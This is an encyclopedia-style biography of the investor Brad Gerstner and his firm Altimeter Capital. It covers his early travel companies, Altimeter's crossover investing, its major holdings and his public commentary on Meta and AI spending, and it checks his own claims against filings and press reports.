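# Brad Gerstner: from lawyer and Harvard MBA to founder of Altimeter Capital

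## From Indiana lawyer to travel entrepreneur, 1971 to 2008

Brad Gerstner (born May 4, 1971, in Goshen, Indiana) is an American technology investor who founded Altimeter Capital in 2008 and still runs it. Altimeter buys shares in start-ups and publicly traded companies. By November 2024 it managed more than $10 billion, according to the Hoover Institution (2024), a research centre at Stanford University that interviewed Gerstner for a podcast. He also co-hosts a technology podcast, BG2, and campaigned for the federal investment accounts that American children born from 2025 to 2028 can receive. Gerstner argues in public about artificial intelligence and American economic policy, and listeners tend to credit his arguments because he invests large sums in technology companies.

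Before 2008 Gerstner worked for a venture capital firm and then for a hedge fund. A venture capital fund buys shares in young private companies and usually waits years for the companies to be sold or listed on a stock exchange. A hedge fund is a lightly regulated fund for wealthy and institutional investors, and it may bet on prices falling as well as rising. The two businesses are connected by the initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, which lets venture capitalists sell their shares and often gives hedge funds their first chance to buy.

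Most of the published information about these early years comes from Gerstner's own talks and from conference biographies, some of it dating from more than twenty years after the events. Company announcements and filings from the time confirm the general outline but not all the details, and the largest gap concerns the first company.

### Indiana, Oxford and the law

Gerstner's father managed a car parts company in a small northern Indiana town. Gerstner told the Hoover Institution that a large corporation bought the company in 1977 and laid off many of the workers, and that his father then started a rival firm to hire them back. Japanese manufacturers were selling cheap cars in America at the time, and by Gerstner's figures, interest rates and inflation were both 13 percent. The new firm ran out of credit and closed.

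Gerstner traces his lasting belief in free markets to this failure. In high school he began reading the stock pages, Adam Smith, and *Free to Choose*, the economist Milton Friedman's popular case for markets and limited government, and concluded that taxes and high interest rates had brought his father down. The story could also support other conclusions, since a corporate takeover and foreign competition, both ordinary market events, did some of the damage. Gerstner also partly credits the later recovery to Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve chairman who had raised interest rates to break inflation. Jon Hartley, who interviewed him, remarked that many people who lived through the decline of American manufacturing reacted very differently. Gerstner has nevertheless kept his interpretation, and it later shaped his views on policy.

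Gerstner's interest in technology dates from the same years. In 1985 his mother, who worked two jobs, brought home an IBM personal computer that she was paying for through payroll deductions. The school newspaper he helped edit bought a Macintosh that year. He has described computers as a possible way out of the Rust Belt, the region of shrinking heavy industry around the Great Lakes.

A Lilly Scholarship paid for Gerstner's studies at Wabash College, a small liberal arts college in Indiana, according to Wabash Magazine's *What Are You Going to Do About This?* (2020). He majored in political science and economics and graduated in 1993. He spent a year at Oxford, from 1991 to 1992, studying philosophy, politics and economics, which was his first time outside the United States. Britain was then arguing over whether to join a European currency, and Gerstner recalls hearing the former prime minister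 Edward Heath debate the question with the Conservative politician Norman Tebbit at the Oxford Union, the student debating society. He still repeats the sceptics' warning that a shared currency without a shared budget would end in bailouts.

Gerstner then attended law school at Indiana University, graduating in 1996. He says he became enthusiastic about the internet there. In November 2023 he told the technology investor Elad Gil, in *Altimeter's Brad Gerstner on Macro, Tech and Startups*, about gathering fellow law students around one of the school's few connected computers to show them Netscape, the first widely popular web browser. After law school he practised securities law, which governs the sale of shares and bonds, at Ice Miller, a large Indianapolis firm. By his own account, he built the firm's first web page and was given its internet work while still a junior associate, because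 he was the only lawyer there who knew much about the internet.

Gerstner then served as Indiana's Deputy Secretary of State, between finishing his law degree in 1996 and starting business school in 1999. The office registers companies, regulates the securities business and oversees elections, so a young securities lawyer was a natural recruit. Gerstner told the Hoover Institution that Richard Lugar, then a United States senator, appointed him. But a senator has no power to fill a state post of this kind, and the elected Secretary of State throughout that period was Sue Anne Gilroy. According to Mary Dieter's 2020 profile for DePauw University, Gilroy had worked for Lugar when he was mayor of Indianapolis and again when he was in the Senate, and she won the state office in 1994 and again four years later. Gerstner also said that Lugar "really pushed me to do that", so Lugar probably encouraged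 or recommended him and Gilroy made the appointment.

In the same period Gerstner took an interest in Indianapolis's small venture capital scene, but he decided it would stay small and left for Harvard Business School. Biographies usually date his MBA from 1999 to 2000, though the degree normally takes two academic years. Gerstner says he went back to school in 1999. If he started that autumn, he would normally have graduated in 2001. To graduate in 2000, he would have needed an earlier start or a shortened course. The dates remain unsettled, but he was either still a student or barely out of the school when his next job began.

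### National Leisure Group

Gerstner had planned to move to California, and interviewed there with Google and with Tellme, a voice-recognition company. He stayed in Boston instead and joined Joel Cutler and David Fialkow, who were setting up a venture capital firm called General Catalyst. Skift (2024), a travel industry publication, puts Gerstner on the founding team in 1999; The Boston Globe (2022), in a profile of Cutler, dates the firm to 2000. General Catalyst is now one of the better-known American venture firms, but at that point it had no track record. According to Gerstner, the partners needed a "launch deal", a first investment good enough to establish the firm's name, and wanted SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, as a partner in it.

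The deal was National Leisure Group, or NLG, which Gerstner described to Gil as mostly Cutler's and Fialkow's idea. Online travel agencies such as Expedia already sold air tickets but had not built systems for selling hotels, cruises and package holidays. NLG would build those systems and license them to the agencies, which would put their own names on them. A customer might buy a cruise on a familiar travel site without knowing that another company's software and call centre were handling the sale.

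That describes the internet strategy fairly, but the company was much older. According to the Globe's profile, Cutler and Fialkow founded NLG, a travel seller, in 1986, well over a decade before General Catalyst existed. Around 1999 they seem to have refounded it with new money and an online plan. The ownership had certainly changed by September 2000, when the travel site Away.com announced a funding round in which NLG took part. *From Partner Away.com (2000)*, the announcement, describes NLG as the "wholly owned leisure travel technology company" of SoftBank's American venture arm and General Catalyst. Gerstner joined a working business already tied to his employers, rather than starting one on the back of a napkin, the phrase he used to Gil about his companies in general.

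The more serious discrepancy is over how it ended. Gerstner told Gil that within a couple of years the business had more than $1 billion in gross bookings (the full price of all the travel it sold) and over $20 million in operating earnings, and that "we would go on to sell that business to Barry Diller in 2001". USA Networks, the television and internet group Diller ran, did announce an agreement to buy NLG on July 16, 2001, the same day it announced the purchase of a controlling stake in Expedia. The press release, which Expedia (2001) still carries on its website, gives no price for NLG but reports that its bookings had more than doubled that year.

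The release also allows a rough check on Gerstner's $1 billion figure. USA Networks expected its travel companies, including Expedia and NLG, to take about $4 billion in bookings in 2001. Expedia had just booked $802 million in a quarter, up 19 percent on the quarter before. If it held that level for the rest of the year, its 2001 total would be about $3.1 billion. That would leave about $900 million for NLG and Hotel Reservations Network, a hotel-booking company, combined. So NLG's bookings were probably well short of $1 billion when Diller agreed to buy it, and Gerstner's figure fits better with the larger company that NLG became two years later.

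USA Networks never completed the purchase. Travel bookings collapsed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the company asked a judge to let it cancel. Acquisition agreements commonly allow a buyer to withdraw if the target's condition worsens badly before the deal closes, and USA Networks argued that the foreseeable slump at NLG qualified. The two sides settled, ending both the lawsuit and the takeover talks. According to Breaking Travel News' *USA Networks Takes Stake In NLG*, USA Networks invested $20 million for a minority stake and made NLG a preferred supplier of cruises and packages to its planned travel channel.

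USA Networks' *Form 10-K* (2002), its annual report to the American securities regulator for 2001, lists Expedia and Hotel Reservations Network among the group's main businesses but not NLG. This is consistent with USA Networks holding only a small stake in NLG. The $20 million figure is based on the companies' own press release.

Gerstner told Gil that he was running a company of 1,200 people on September 11 and had to bring them into a room and let 700 go. He did not name the company, but it was most likely NLG. He has since cited the episode as the reason he can sympathise with founders in trouble. Two Boston hedge fund managers, Paul Reeder of PAR Capital and Seth Klarman of Baupost, also invested in what he called his first company. They presumably did so after September 2000, when SoftBank and General Catalyst reportedly owned all of NLG. Reeder later gave Gerstner a job.

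Gerstner was still in charge of NLG two years after the supposed sale, when it agreed in October 2003 to pay $110 million in cash for the American cruise business of MyTravel, a British holiday company that was selling assets to cope with its debts. TravelAge West's *MyTravel Units Find Buyers* (2003) quotes him as president and co-chief executive of NLG. The company's press release, which Jim Cassidy copied in full to an online discussion group as *NLG to purchase MyTravel's US Cruise Division* (2003), shows how far NLG had moved from licensing software. The purchase added a telephone sales operation with six call centres, a chain of more than 400 franchisees, and more than 400 agents working from home. NLG expected the combined business to serve over a million customers in 2003.

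Carnival, the cruise operator, lent NLG about $30 million towards the price, according to Travel Weekly's *NLG sold to World Travel Holdings*. The loan makes sense for Carnival because NLG was its biggest seller. World Travel Holdings, a New York travel group, acquired NLG on July 11, 2006, according to the group's *Our History*. Neither company disclosed the sale price. An unnamed cruise industry veteran told Travel Weekly that the owners had once wanted at least $100 million, and guessed that they got much less. By the time of the sale, Gerstner had left for PAR Capital.

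The 2001 deal with Diller did bring in money, but he never owned the company. Describing it as "sold to Barry Diller" leaves out the lawsuit and almost five more years of independence. It also gives Gerstner too little credit as a manager, since keeping a travel company alive after September 2001 and then committing further to cruises was arguably harder than selling it in July 2001 would have been.

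### Open List and Room 77

Open List was a smaller company, and its records are much clearer. It was a "vertical" local search engine, which searched within particular subjects instead of across the whole web. Its software pulled information on places and services from many sources and sorted it into categories such as travel, entertainment, property and health. The company also sold advertising matched to what users were looking at.

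Marchex, an internet advertising company in Seattle, bought Open List's assets on May 26, 2006, for up to $13 million. According to Marchex's *Form 8-K* (2006), a notice that listed companies must file after important events, the price was $6 million in cash and $7 million in Marchex shares. Shares worth $2 million would vest over thirty months and could be forfeited. Marchex also put $600,000 of the cash and some of the other shares into escrow for a year to cover any claims against the sellers. It took over the technology, the contracts and the name, while Open List's owners kept the company's existing cash and most of its liabilities.

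Biographies call Gerstner the founder of Open List. The sale agreement gives him a narrower title, stockholder representative, which means he acted for all the sellers in disputes and other business after closing. Buyers usually want a representative the other shareholders trust, so the title is consistent with his being a founder or leading investor but doesn't prove he was either. Gerstner had joined PAR Capital in 2005, so he was settling his own start-up's affairs while managing other people's money at PAR.

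Biographies list Room 77 with Gerstner's earlier companies, but most of its history falls in the Altimeter years. It was a hotel search site whose selling point was detail about individual rooms. Skift's *The five angel investors who rule the world of travel startups* (2013) names Gerstner as Room 77's founder and as one of five leading travel "angels", people who put their own money into very young companies. In the article, Erik Blachford, a former chief executive of Expedia, describes using the site to compare the room he had booked with others in the hotel.

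Speaker pages say Gerstner sold Room 77 to Google in 2012, but later reports make that unlikely. Customers were still using the site under its own name in April 2013, when Blachford's anecdote appeared, though a buyer could have left it running. Reports from April 2014 describe Google licensing Room 77's software and hiring many of its engineers, which does not amount to buying the company. Lola, a Boston travel start-up, bought what remained in 2016, which it could hardly have done if Google had owned the whole company since 2012. Investors may have done well out of the licence, but nobody has published the terms.

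Gerstner describes these ventures more modestly in conversation than the speaker pages do. He told Gil that the three businesses he had started before Altimeter were "base hits, doubles", baseball terms for useful but unspectacular results, though to someone from a poor family they felt like home runs. That seems about right, since the Open List sale was small by the standards of the industry and NLG's eventual price was apparently a disappointment. Gerstner came away with enough money to stop worrying about it and a detailed knowledge of how people book travel online.

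### PAR Capital

Gerstner could use that knowledge at PAR Capital, where he was a portfolio manager from 2005 to 2008. Paul Reeder had started the Boston hedge fund in 1991 with, by Gerstner's account, less than $5 million. Skift credits Gerstner with building PAR's technology practice.

Gerstner calls Reeder his mentor and says Reeder trained him in the hedge fund business. He says the method in those years was to study one field until he understood it better than other investors did, buy when the price did not yet reflect that understanding, and hold while the company grew. Travel and other specialised search businesses suited this approach. Someone who had run the booking systems behind the large travel sites could judge better than most analysts in Boston or New York whether such a site would keep its customers. One obvious weakness is that an investor who knows one industry well may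 end up owning too much of it.

Reeder's example also suggested that a hedge fund could invest in more than listed shares, since he and Klarman had both backed Gerstner's own private company. Biographies credit Gerstner with three private investments at PAR: Zillow, the property website; ITA Software, whose programs searched airline fares and schedules; and Farecast, which predicted whether a fare would rise or fall. It is uncertain how far each was his own decision. The evidence is strongest for his ties to Zillow. Gerstner told Gil that he sat on Zillow's board in 2007, and Zillow's co-founder Rich Barton, who had earlier founded Expedia, was one of the five travel angels on Skift's list. Another was Hugh Crean, formerly Farecast's chief executive. These people had known one another since the first years of online travel and kept investing in each other's companies.

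As a Zillow board member in 2007, Gerstner watched stock market investors put large sums into private companies. He thought many of them had no idea what they were doing, and that someone trained in both public and private investing could do better. By the end of that year he was planning his own firm to invest in both kinds of companies, and he went ahead with it in 2008 as the financial crisis took hold.

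## How Altimeter Capital was founded and how it invests

At the end of 2007 some endowments, the investment funds that support universities and charities, promised Gerstner money for his new firm. He told Gil that the amount discussed was "a couple of hundred million dollars". Hardly any of it can have arrived, because he opened in the autumn of 2008 with less than $5 million. That figure also appears in Phocuswright's conference biography, *Brad Gerstner*. Other published accounts give it as less than $3 million, from friends and family. Both can be true, and either sum is tiny for a hedge fund. At the 2 percent annual fee then common, $5 million would have brought in $100,000 a year to cover rent, salaries and research.

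Gerstner also had difficulty finding a prime broker, a bank that holds a hedge fund's securities, settles its trades and lends it money or shares. He says several bankers were happy to sign him up but did not know whether their banks would exist in six months. A UBS banker gave him the same warning and took him on. UBS was still one of four prime brokers to Altimeter's main hedge fund in March 2026, according to Hedge Funds List's *Altimeter Partners Fund, L.P*.

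Gerstner went ahead because he saw 2008 as a crisis of financial institutions, one that had not slowed the technology companies he followed. He also had examples to follow. Klarman had started Baupost in the recession of 1981 with less than $20 million, Reeder had opened PAR in 1991 during another banking crisis, and Chase Coleman had founded Tiger Global after the internet bubble burst in 2001. These examples are selective, since managers who start in a recession and fail seldom become mentors.

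### The Priceline purchase

Altimeter's first purchase was Priceline, the online travel company now called Booking Holdings. Sramana Mitra's *Online Travel* (2008), written that November, reported that Priceline's quarterly revenue had risen 35 percent from a year earlier, but its share price had fallen from more than $140 to $53.80 within the year.

Gerstner has used Priceline as a case study when visiting a securities analysis class at Columbia Business School. He argues that Wall Street analysts could have worked out the company's prospects in 2005 but were looking only one or two quarters ahead. Priceline bought Booking.com, a hotel reservation site, in July 2005. By 2010 its international business, most of it Booking.com, produced about 82 percent of operating income, according to Priceline's annual report on CapEdge. Total revenue had roughly tripled in five years, to $3.1 billion.

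The details of the first trade are less certain. Gerstner told Gil he made it on November 1, 2008, but that was a Saturday, when American exchanges are closed. He told the Hoover Institution that he bought on October 1, at $45 a share. Priceline had not traded below $62.59 in the three months before that date, so the price would have had to fall 28 percent in a day. The stock's low for the last quarter of 2008 was $45.15, which Sramana Mitra places in October. Its lowest daily close of the year was about $47, according to the figures in Macrotrends' *Booking Holdings*.

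Skift gives the price as $50, which fits better with a purchase in early November. Altimeter's client brochure dates the firm's founding to October 2008, while the Phocuswright biography dates its launch to November. Gerstner most likely set up the firm in October and began trading in the first days of November.

Gerstner said in November 2024 that a Booking share was worth more than $4,000. A rise from $45 to $4,000 over 16 years is an annual return of (4,000 ÷ 45)^(1/16) − 1, or about 32 percent, and starting from $50 lowers the result by less than one percentage point. Booking has since split each share into 25, according to Kiplinger's *What Booking's Massive 25-for-1 Stock Split Means for Investors*. The new shares closed at $159.58 on November 13, 2026, according to Equibles' *Booking Holdings Inc*. That equals about $3,990 for an old share, which lowers the annual return to about 28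 percent over 18 years.

This is the return on one share that did extremely well, and Altimeter's clients may not have earned it even on their Priceline investment. Altimeter reports holdings on Form 13F, a quarterly filing in which large managers list their US-traded shares and some options. Booking made up 9.6 percent of the listed holdings at the end of 2018, according to HoldingsIntel's *Brad Gerstner Portfolio*. It does not appear among the June 2026 holdings in Equibles' *Altimeter Capital Management, LP*, so Altimeter sold its remaining shares between those dates. The fund's return also depends on its other investments, its bets on falling prices and its fees.

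### Crossover investing

Priceline was a listed company, but Gerstner had planned from the start to invest in private ones as well. Investing in both through one firm is called crossover investing. He argues that each kind of investment produces information useful for the other.

An analyst considering a young database company might try the product, talk to its first customers and learn which established supplier they expect to drop. Colleagues who own the supplier's shares might then sell them or bet on a fall. Gerstner's own example was using what the firm hears from start-ups to help decide whether to buy or sell Nvidia, the chipmaker. Securities law limits this approach by restricting trading on important confidential information about a listed company.

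People who follow listed companies every day also know what growth and profits stock market investors will pay for, so they can estimate what a start-up might be worth after an IPO and advise its founders on getting there. Gerstner told Gil that a new firm needed a "wedge" to compete with established venture investors such as Sequoia, and that this knowledge was Altimeter's. Altimeter could also offer to remain a shareholder after the IPO, when many venture funds sell.

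Investing in both private and public companies also gives Altimeter more than one chance to invest in a company. Private companies sell shares in successive rounds, called Series A, B, C and so on. A firm that invests only at Series B has little use for its research once it loses a deal. Altimeter can lose the Series B, or decline it as too expensive, and still buy in a later round or at the IPO. Gerstner says the firm has bought shares in more than 100 IPOs.

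Altimeter concentrates on Series B and C. It usually leaves Series A to others because it does not have the staff to help a founder hire a first engineer and spend two or three years finding customers. In November 2023 it had five people working mainly on listed shares, and Gerstner said everyone in the firm had a "major" in either public or private investing and a "minor" in the other. They sat in an open office so they would hear one another's ideas.

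Many potential clients disliked the plan and told Gerstner to pick one kind of investing and be great at it. He points out that Warren Buffett owned both private and listed companies in the 1950s, and blames clients for the industry later dividing into specialists. But the clients had practical reasons for their advice. An endowment often sets aside separate sums for venture capital and hedge funds, which charge fees and return money on different schedules. It may also reasonably doubt that one team can be excellent at both.

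Altimeter runs a hedge fund and a second fund that mainly buys listed shares to hold. Clients put in all their money up front, and neither fund has a fixed end date. Its venture capital funds collect clients' money over time and usually have a fixed life. It also sets up funds that each invest in a single private company. Clients can therefore choose between public and private investing, although the hedge fund may put part of its money into private companies.

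### Snowflake

Altimeter's best-known investment is Snowflake, which sells database software that runs in the cloud. Snowflake separated data storage from computing, so customers could expand either without paying for more of the other. By Gerstner's account, when Altimeter first invested, Snowflake had spent three years on its product and had ten test customers but no revenue. The investment valued the company at $170 million.

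Altimeter's analysts could use the software and call the test customers. The firm then invested again at each later stage, starting with a Series C that valued Snowflake at $500 million. Gerstner argues that paying three times as much for the same company was justified because the risk was falling faster than the price was rising.

Suppose a start-up will end up worth either $10 billion or nothing. If its chance of success is 5 percent, its expected value is $500 million, about three times a price of $170 million. If good results raise the chance to 25 percent, the expected value becomes $2.5 billion, five times a price of $500 million. The later purchase is the better bet despite the higher price, provided the investor has judged the chances correctly.

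By November 2023 Snowflake was worth more than $50 billion, nearly 300 times its value when Altimeter first invested. Each early share gained less than that because Snowflake issued new shares as it grew, and shares bought in later rounds gained much less. Gerstner also told Gil that about 90 percent of the firm's venture profits came from companies with less than $5 million in revenue when it invested. Snowflake alone may account for much of that profit.

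Altimeter has since parted with most of its Snowflake stake. HoldingsIntel's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP* lists 32.2 million shares in March 2021, worth $7.4 billion. By September 2026 Altimeter held 1.9 million, worth $654 million, according to Agent402's *Altimeter Capital Management 13F holdings*. It may have sold the other shares or given some of them directly to its clients, as venture funds often do after an IPO.

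### Concentration and the United campaign

In March 2021 Snowflake made up 52.8 percent of the holdings on Altimeter's 13F. Few managers would let one stock grow so large, but Gerstner chooses to own few companies. He looks for "super cycles", his name for long waves of technology such as the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing. He believes the main winners of each wave emerge within three or four years and then grow for a long time, so the investor's job is to identify them and hold on. In September 2026 the firm reported 17 positions, and the ten largest made up 85.8 percent of the total value.

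Altimeter's investment in United Airlines shows the risk of concentrating a portfolio. In January 2016 Altimeter and PAR Capital, Gerstner's former employer, began pressing the airline's parent company, United Continental, to replace members of its board. Gerstner publicly complained of poor results and decisions. United eventually agreed to change its board, and Altimeter remained a large shareholder. At the end of 2018 United accounted for 35.5 percent of Altimeter's 13F holdings.

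Then the pandemic stopped most air travel, and a better board at United could do little about that. In the first quarter of 2020 the reported value of the United stake fell by $700 million, or 67 percent, according to Blarkad's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP*. The 13F total fell 25.5 percent, and United accounted for about three-fifths of the drop. Altimeter's Expedia shares also lost value. By investing in travel, which he knew well, Gerstner had left the firm exposed to one industry. Its clients may have lost less than these figures suggest, because a 13F omits bets on falling prices.

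Gerstner defends Altimeter's concentrated portfolio by saying that the firm researches its companies deeply and thinks "like owners". According to HoldingsIntel, Altimeter had held the positions on its March 2026 filing for an average of four years, a long time for a hedge fund. But in the third quarter of 2015 it sold out of 41 positions and ended with 19, by the count in SmartMoneyDB's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP*, though some of the 41 may have been options.

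### Private holdings

Shares in private companies carry a different risk, because the owner may be unable to sell them when clients want their money back. Altimeter keeps most such investments in funds whose clients have agreed to wait. It is harder to tell how much of its hedge fund is in private companies. Altimeter put the hedge fund's gross assets at $9.0 billion in March 2026, but the whole firm's 13F for the end of 2025 came to only $6.66 billion, according to Blarkad. The hedge fund must therefore hold at least $2.3 billion in assets that a 13F leaves out, which could include cash and foreign shares as well as private companies.

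Private shares are also hard to value, because a private company may go a year or more without selling stock, while a listed share gets a new price every few seconds. After the technology slump of 2022, Gil observed that listed companies had fallen by 50 to 80 percent while private valuations had hardly moved. Jon Hartley, interviewing Gerstner for the Hoover Institution, mentioned a critical term for this, "volatility laundering," which means that an investment seems steadier only because it is rarely repriced.

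Hartley then changed the subject, so Gerstner did not answer the criticism. Earlier in the interview, Gerstner had said that companies should go public sooner and blamed regulation for keeping them private. He had also said that Altimeter invests in large private companies as if they were listed. But its clients depend on estimates of a private company's value until it is sold or listed. The hedge fund's regulatory filing reports a figure of 56 percent for assets valued, which appears to be the share priced by someone independent of Altimeter.

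### Growth, two SPACs and the fall from the 2021 peak

Altimeter was still a fairly small firm when it raised its first venture capital fund, of $75 million, in July 2013. Its hedge fund then had about $600 million, according to PhocusWire. Gerstner told Skift (2013) that he would keep making personal investments of up to $100,000 in start-ups and that larger ones would come from the new fund. He expected to invest a good deal of the fund in travel. Ten years later the firm was investing its sixth venture fund, of about $1.5 billion, and raising its seventh, of $1 billion.

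During the boom of 2020 and 2021, Altimeter also launched two SPACs, which are listed shell companies that raise money and then merge with a private company to take it public. Altimeter Growth Corp. raised $450 million in 2020 and agreed in April 2021 to merge with Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Singapore. Grab's shares fell by about a fifth on their first day of trading, in December 2021.

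Grab's shares did not recover enough to give Altimeter's warrants much value. Each warrant is a right to buy a Grab share for $11.50 before a deadline. In June 2026 Altimeter's 3.5 million warrants were worth $157,590, or 4.5 cents each, so investors saw almost no chance of the shares trading above $11.50 in time. The other SPAC, Altimeter Growth Corp. 2, raised $450 million in January 2021 but found no suitable company to merge with, and Altimeter liquidated it in December 2022. Investors in a liquidated SPAC normally get their money back.

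The firm's total assets peaked in 2021 at more than $21 billion, according to Gerstner. By November 2023 they had fallen to just over $10 billion, split about equally between listed and private investments. Part of the decline was money returned to investors. Gerstner said Altimeter had returned more than $6 billion in profits to them, more than it had ever raised from them. Even if it paid all of that out after the peak, falling share prices in 2022 probably explain most of the remaining decline of about $5 billion.

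### Current size and returns

Altimeter has since grown again. The assets it reports each year to the American securities regulator on Form ADV rose from $8.6 billion in 2023 to $10.7 billion in 2024, $12.7 billion in 2025 and $18.75 billion in 2026, according to Equibles. The firm had 35 employees at the latest filing, according to FINTRX's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP*.

Other published totals are often much lower because they come from the 13F, which leaves out private companies, cash, bets on falling prices and most foreign shares. TipRanks' *Altimeter Capital Management, LLC*, for example, gives $6.93 billion as the firm's assets under management in mid-2025, when its Form ADV showed $12.7 billion. Form ADV can overstate how much client money is invested, since it counts sums clients have promised to venture funds but not yet paid in, as well as assets bought with borrowed money.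 Altimeter's own figures also differ in places. Its brochure gives $8.06 billion for the end of 2023, well below the $10.7 billion the firm filed a few months later, and the reason is unclear.

A 13F total can also jump when the firm has bought very little. Altimeter's rose from $5.7 billion to about $9.8 billion between March and June 2026. About $1.6 billion of the increase came from Cerebras, a chip company that appeared on the form for the first time, though Altimeter had first backed it years earlier as a private investor.

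Altimeter's returns are harder to establish than its size. According to the Phocuswright biography, which relies on the firm's own figures, Altimeter earned more than 25 percent a year after fees over its first eight years. At that rate, an investor's money would have grown about sixfold. The claim predates the losses of 2020 and 2022. Technology shares also did very well in these years. Gerstner told the Hoover Institution that they had returned 17 percent a year over 15 years, against 6 percent for the rest of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At 17 percent, money grows about three and a half times in eight years, so much of Altimeter's stated return could have come from owning technology companies.

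Outside estimates of Altimeter's returns vary too widely to show how well it has performed. One calculation from 13F filings put the average return at about 30 percent a year in the decade from 2011. TipRanks, also using 13F filings, calculated a total gain of 26.67 percent between January 2016 and mid-2025, or about 2.5 percent a year. Such estimates rely on guesses about when in each quarter Altimeter traded, and they leave out its fees and private investments. The errors can be large. HoldingsIntel estimated that Altimeter paid an average of $244 a share for its Snowflake stake, close to the price when the stock first appeared in a 13F. It therefore recorded a 6 percent loss in March 2021 on Altimeter's most profitable known investment.

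## How Gerstner became a public voice on AI investment

On October 24, 2022, late in that year's slump in technology shares, Gerstner published "Time to Get Fit", an open letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Altimeter then owned about 2 million Meta shares, according to Tech.co's *Meta Investor Slams Zuckerberg, Pushes to Reduce Staff Costs by 20%*. The letter made national news and brought Gerstner an audience well beyond investors.

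### The letter to Meta

Gerstner argued that years of near-zero interest rates had left Meta with "too many people, too many ideas, too little urgency". Its staff had grown from 25,000 to 85,000 in four years. The blog drifters-off reproduces his three demands. He wanted Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20 percent, lower yearly capital spending from $30 billion to $25 billion, and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse, the virtual worlds after which Zuckerberg had renamed the company.

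Five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gerstner wrote that a smaller metaverse budget at Meta would let investors "focus on the core business and the breakthroughs in AI". Meta had recently raised that budget from $10 billion to $15 billion a year, according to Payment Expert's *Time to get fit* (2022).

On November 9, about two weeks after the letter, Meta laid off 11,000 people, roughly 13 percent of its staff. It announced another 10,000 job cuts in March 2023, when Zuckerberg explained the company's "Year of Efficiency" in a public memo.

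The letter probably had little to do with the first layoffs. Altimeter owned less than a tenth of one percent of Meta, and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so Gerstner could not force the company to make cuts. Meta had also been under pressure for months. In July it had reported its first fall in revenue, according to The Hill's *Meta shareholder tells company to cut staff, 'get fit and focused'*, and its shares had lost more than 60 percent that year, as Botros (2022) reported in Fortune. Other investors were already expressing doubts, according to Newsio (2022). Meta had frozen hiring in September, and a company needs weeks to plan a layoff of that size.

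Meta also ignored part of the advice. Its staff shrank by more than a fifth, but two days after the letter the company forecast higher capital spending for 2023, and its metaverse division lost about $16 billion that year. At most, the letter made it easier for Zuckerberg to defend cuts he had other reasons to make.

Gerstner told Gil in 2023 that he had meant the letter for all of Silicon Valley. He praised Zuckerberg's leadership and gave him the credit for cutting waste. But he also called the March memo Zuckerberg's "response letter", which suggests a more direct connection between the two than the dates support.

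### BG2 and the question to Sam Altman

Around the start of 2024, Gerstner began a podcast, BG2, with Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist at Benchmark whom he had long known. They discussed markets and technology companies, often with the companies' executives. By the autumn of 2025, the show carried only Gerstner's name. He still hosts it, sometimes with colleagues. Clark Tang, an Altimeter partner, joined him for a June 2026 episode on SpaceX's stock market listing, according to The Transcript Desk's *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*.

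The best-known episode of BG2 came out on October 31, 2025. Gerstner's guests were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, a large OpenAI shareholder. BG2 presented it as a discussion of a $3 trillion AI build-out. OpenAI had been rapidly signing contracts for chips and data centres, and Gerstner asked how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. He called this "the single biggest question" hanging over the market, as quoted in Briefly's *Sam Altman shuts down question about how OpenAI can commit to spending*.

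The commitments covered the next four to five years, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Spread evenly over five years, they would cost $280 billion a year, more than twenty times the revenue Gerstner quoted.

Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion, then offered to find a buyer if Gerstner wanted to sell his OpenAI shares. Plenty of the company's critics would gladly own the stock themselves, Altman said, and if OpenAI were listed he would welcome short sellers, who bet on a fall. The Deep Dive's *Altman Waves Off Critics On OpenAI’s $1.4T Spending Commitments* reports that he also conceded OpenAI might fail to carry out its plans and left the interview a few minutes later. In Fortune, Ma (2025) described him as extremely bullish about revenue.

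The offer to find a buyer showed that investors still wanted OpenAI shares, but it did not explain how the company would pay its bills, as many listeners noticed. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a daily technology show, reported widespread scepticism among investors. It also made two points missing from the interview: OpenAI would need $100 billion to $200 billion in yearly revenue within five to seven years, and the contracts' cancellation terms were secret, so outsiders could not tell how much of the $1.4 trillion OpenAI was obliged to spend.

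TBPN Digest also called the interview "soft-ball". That fits the setting, a friendly conversation between business partners and a shareholder, but the question was direct and the answer revealing. The following week Gerstner went on All-In, another technology podcast, to discuss the reaction and a remark by OpenAI's finance chief about a federal "backstop", which had made matters worse.

### The AltaVista warning

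Gerstner had been thinking about the risks of investing in AI companies well before he questioned Altman. In his November 2023 talk with Gil, he said AI would be as large as the internet and that Altimeter would probably invest in it for the next two decades. But he also said an investor could be right about that and still lose money.

His example was internet search in 1998. Investors correctly expected search to be a huge business. AltaVista, Lycos, Infoseek and Ask Jeeves all had fast-growing revenue, because advertisers wanted to be online and had few other places to go. Venture capital firms felt they had to own one of them. According to Gerstner, all four became worthless, while someone who waited for Google's IPO in 2004 could have had 95 percent of the profits ever made in search. He says he bought shares in that IPO.

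Gerstner said he was "haunted" by AltaVista and Ask Jeeves. His account simplifies the history a little, since Ask Jeeves sold for about $1.85 billion in 2005 to a company run by Barry Diller. But he was right that early revenue gave almost no indication of which search company would last, which was an uncomfortable point for AI investors in 2023. He also thought Google was at risk. When he asked the audience who had recently used a chatbot for something they would once have searched for, about half raised their hands.

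### The revenue test of 2026

By September 2026, the question was whether the leading AI companies could earn enough to pay for the data centres being built for them. Gerstner set out the calculation at the All-In podcast's annual conference. The fullest account of it is 许's *“AI交易”还能继续吗？* ("Can the 'AI trade' continue?"), published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

The calculation begins with the businesses that buy AI from the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. These businesses pay for AI partly out of what they save on staff. Gerstner cited Uber, which planned to grow about 20 percent without adding employees, and Snowflake, which planned to grow about 30 percent with a hiring freeze. He had made a similar argument to Meta in 2022, before the AI boom, writing that large technology companies could earn as much with far fewer people.

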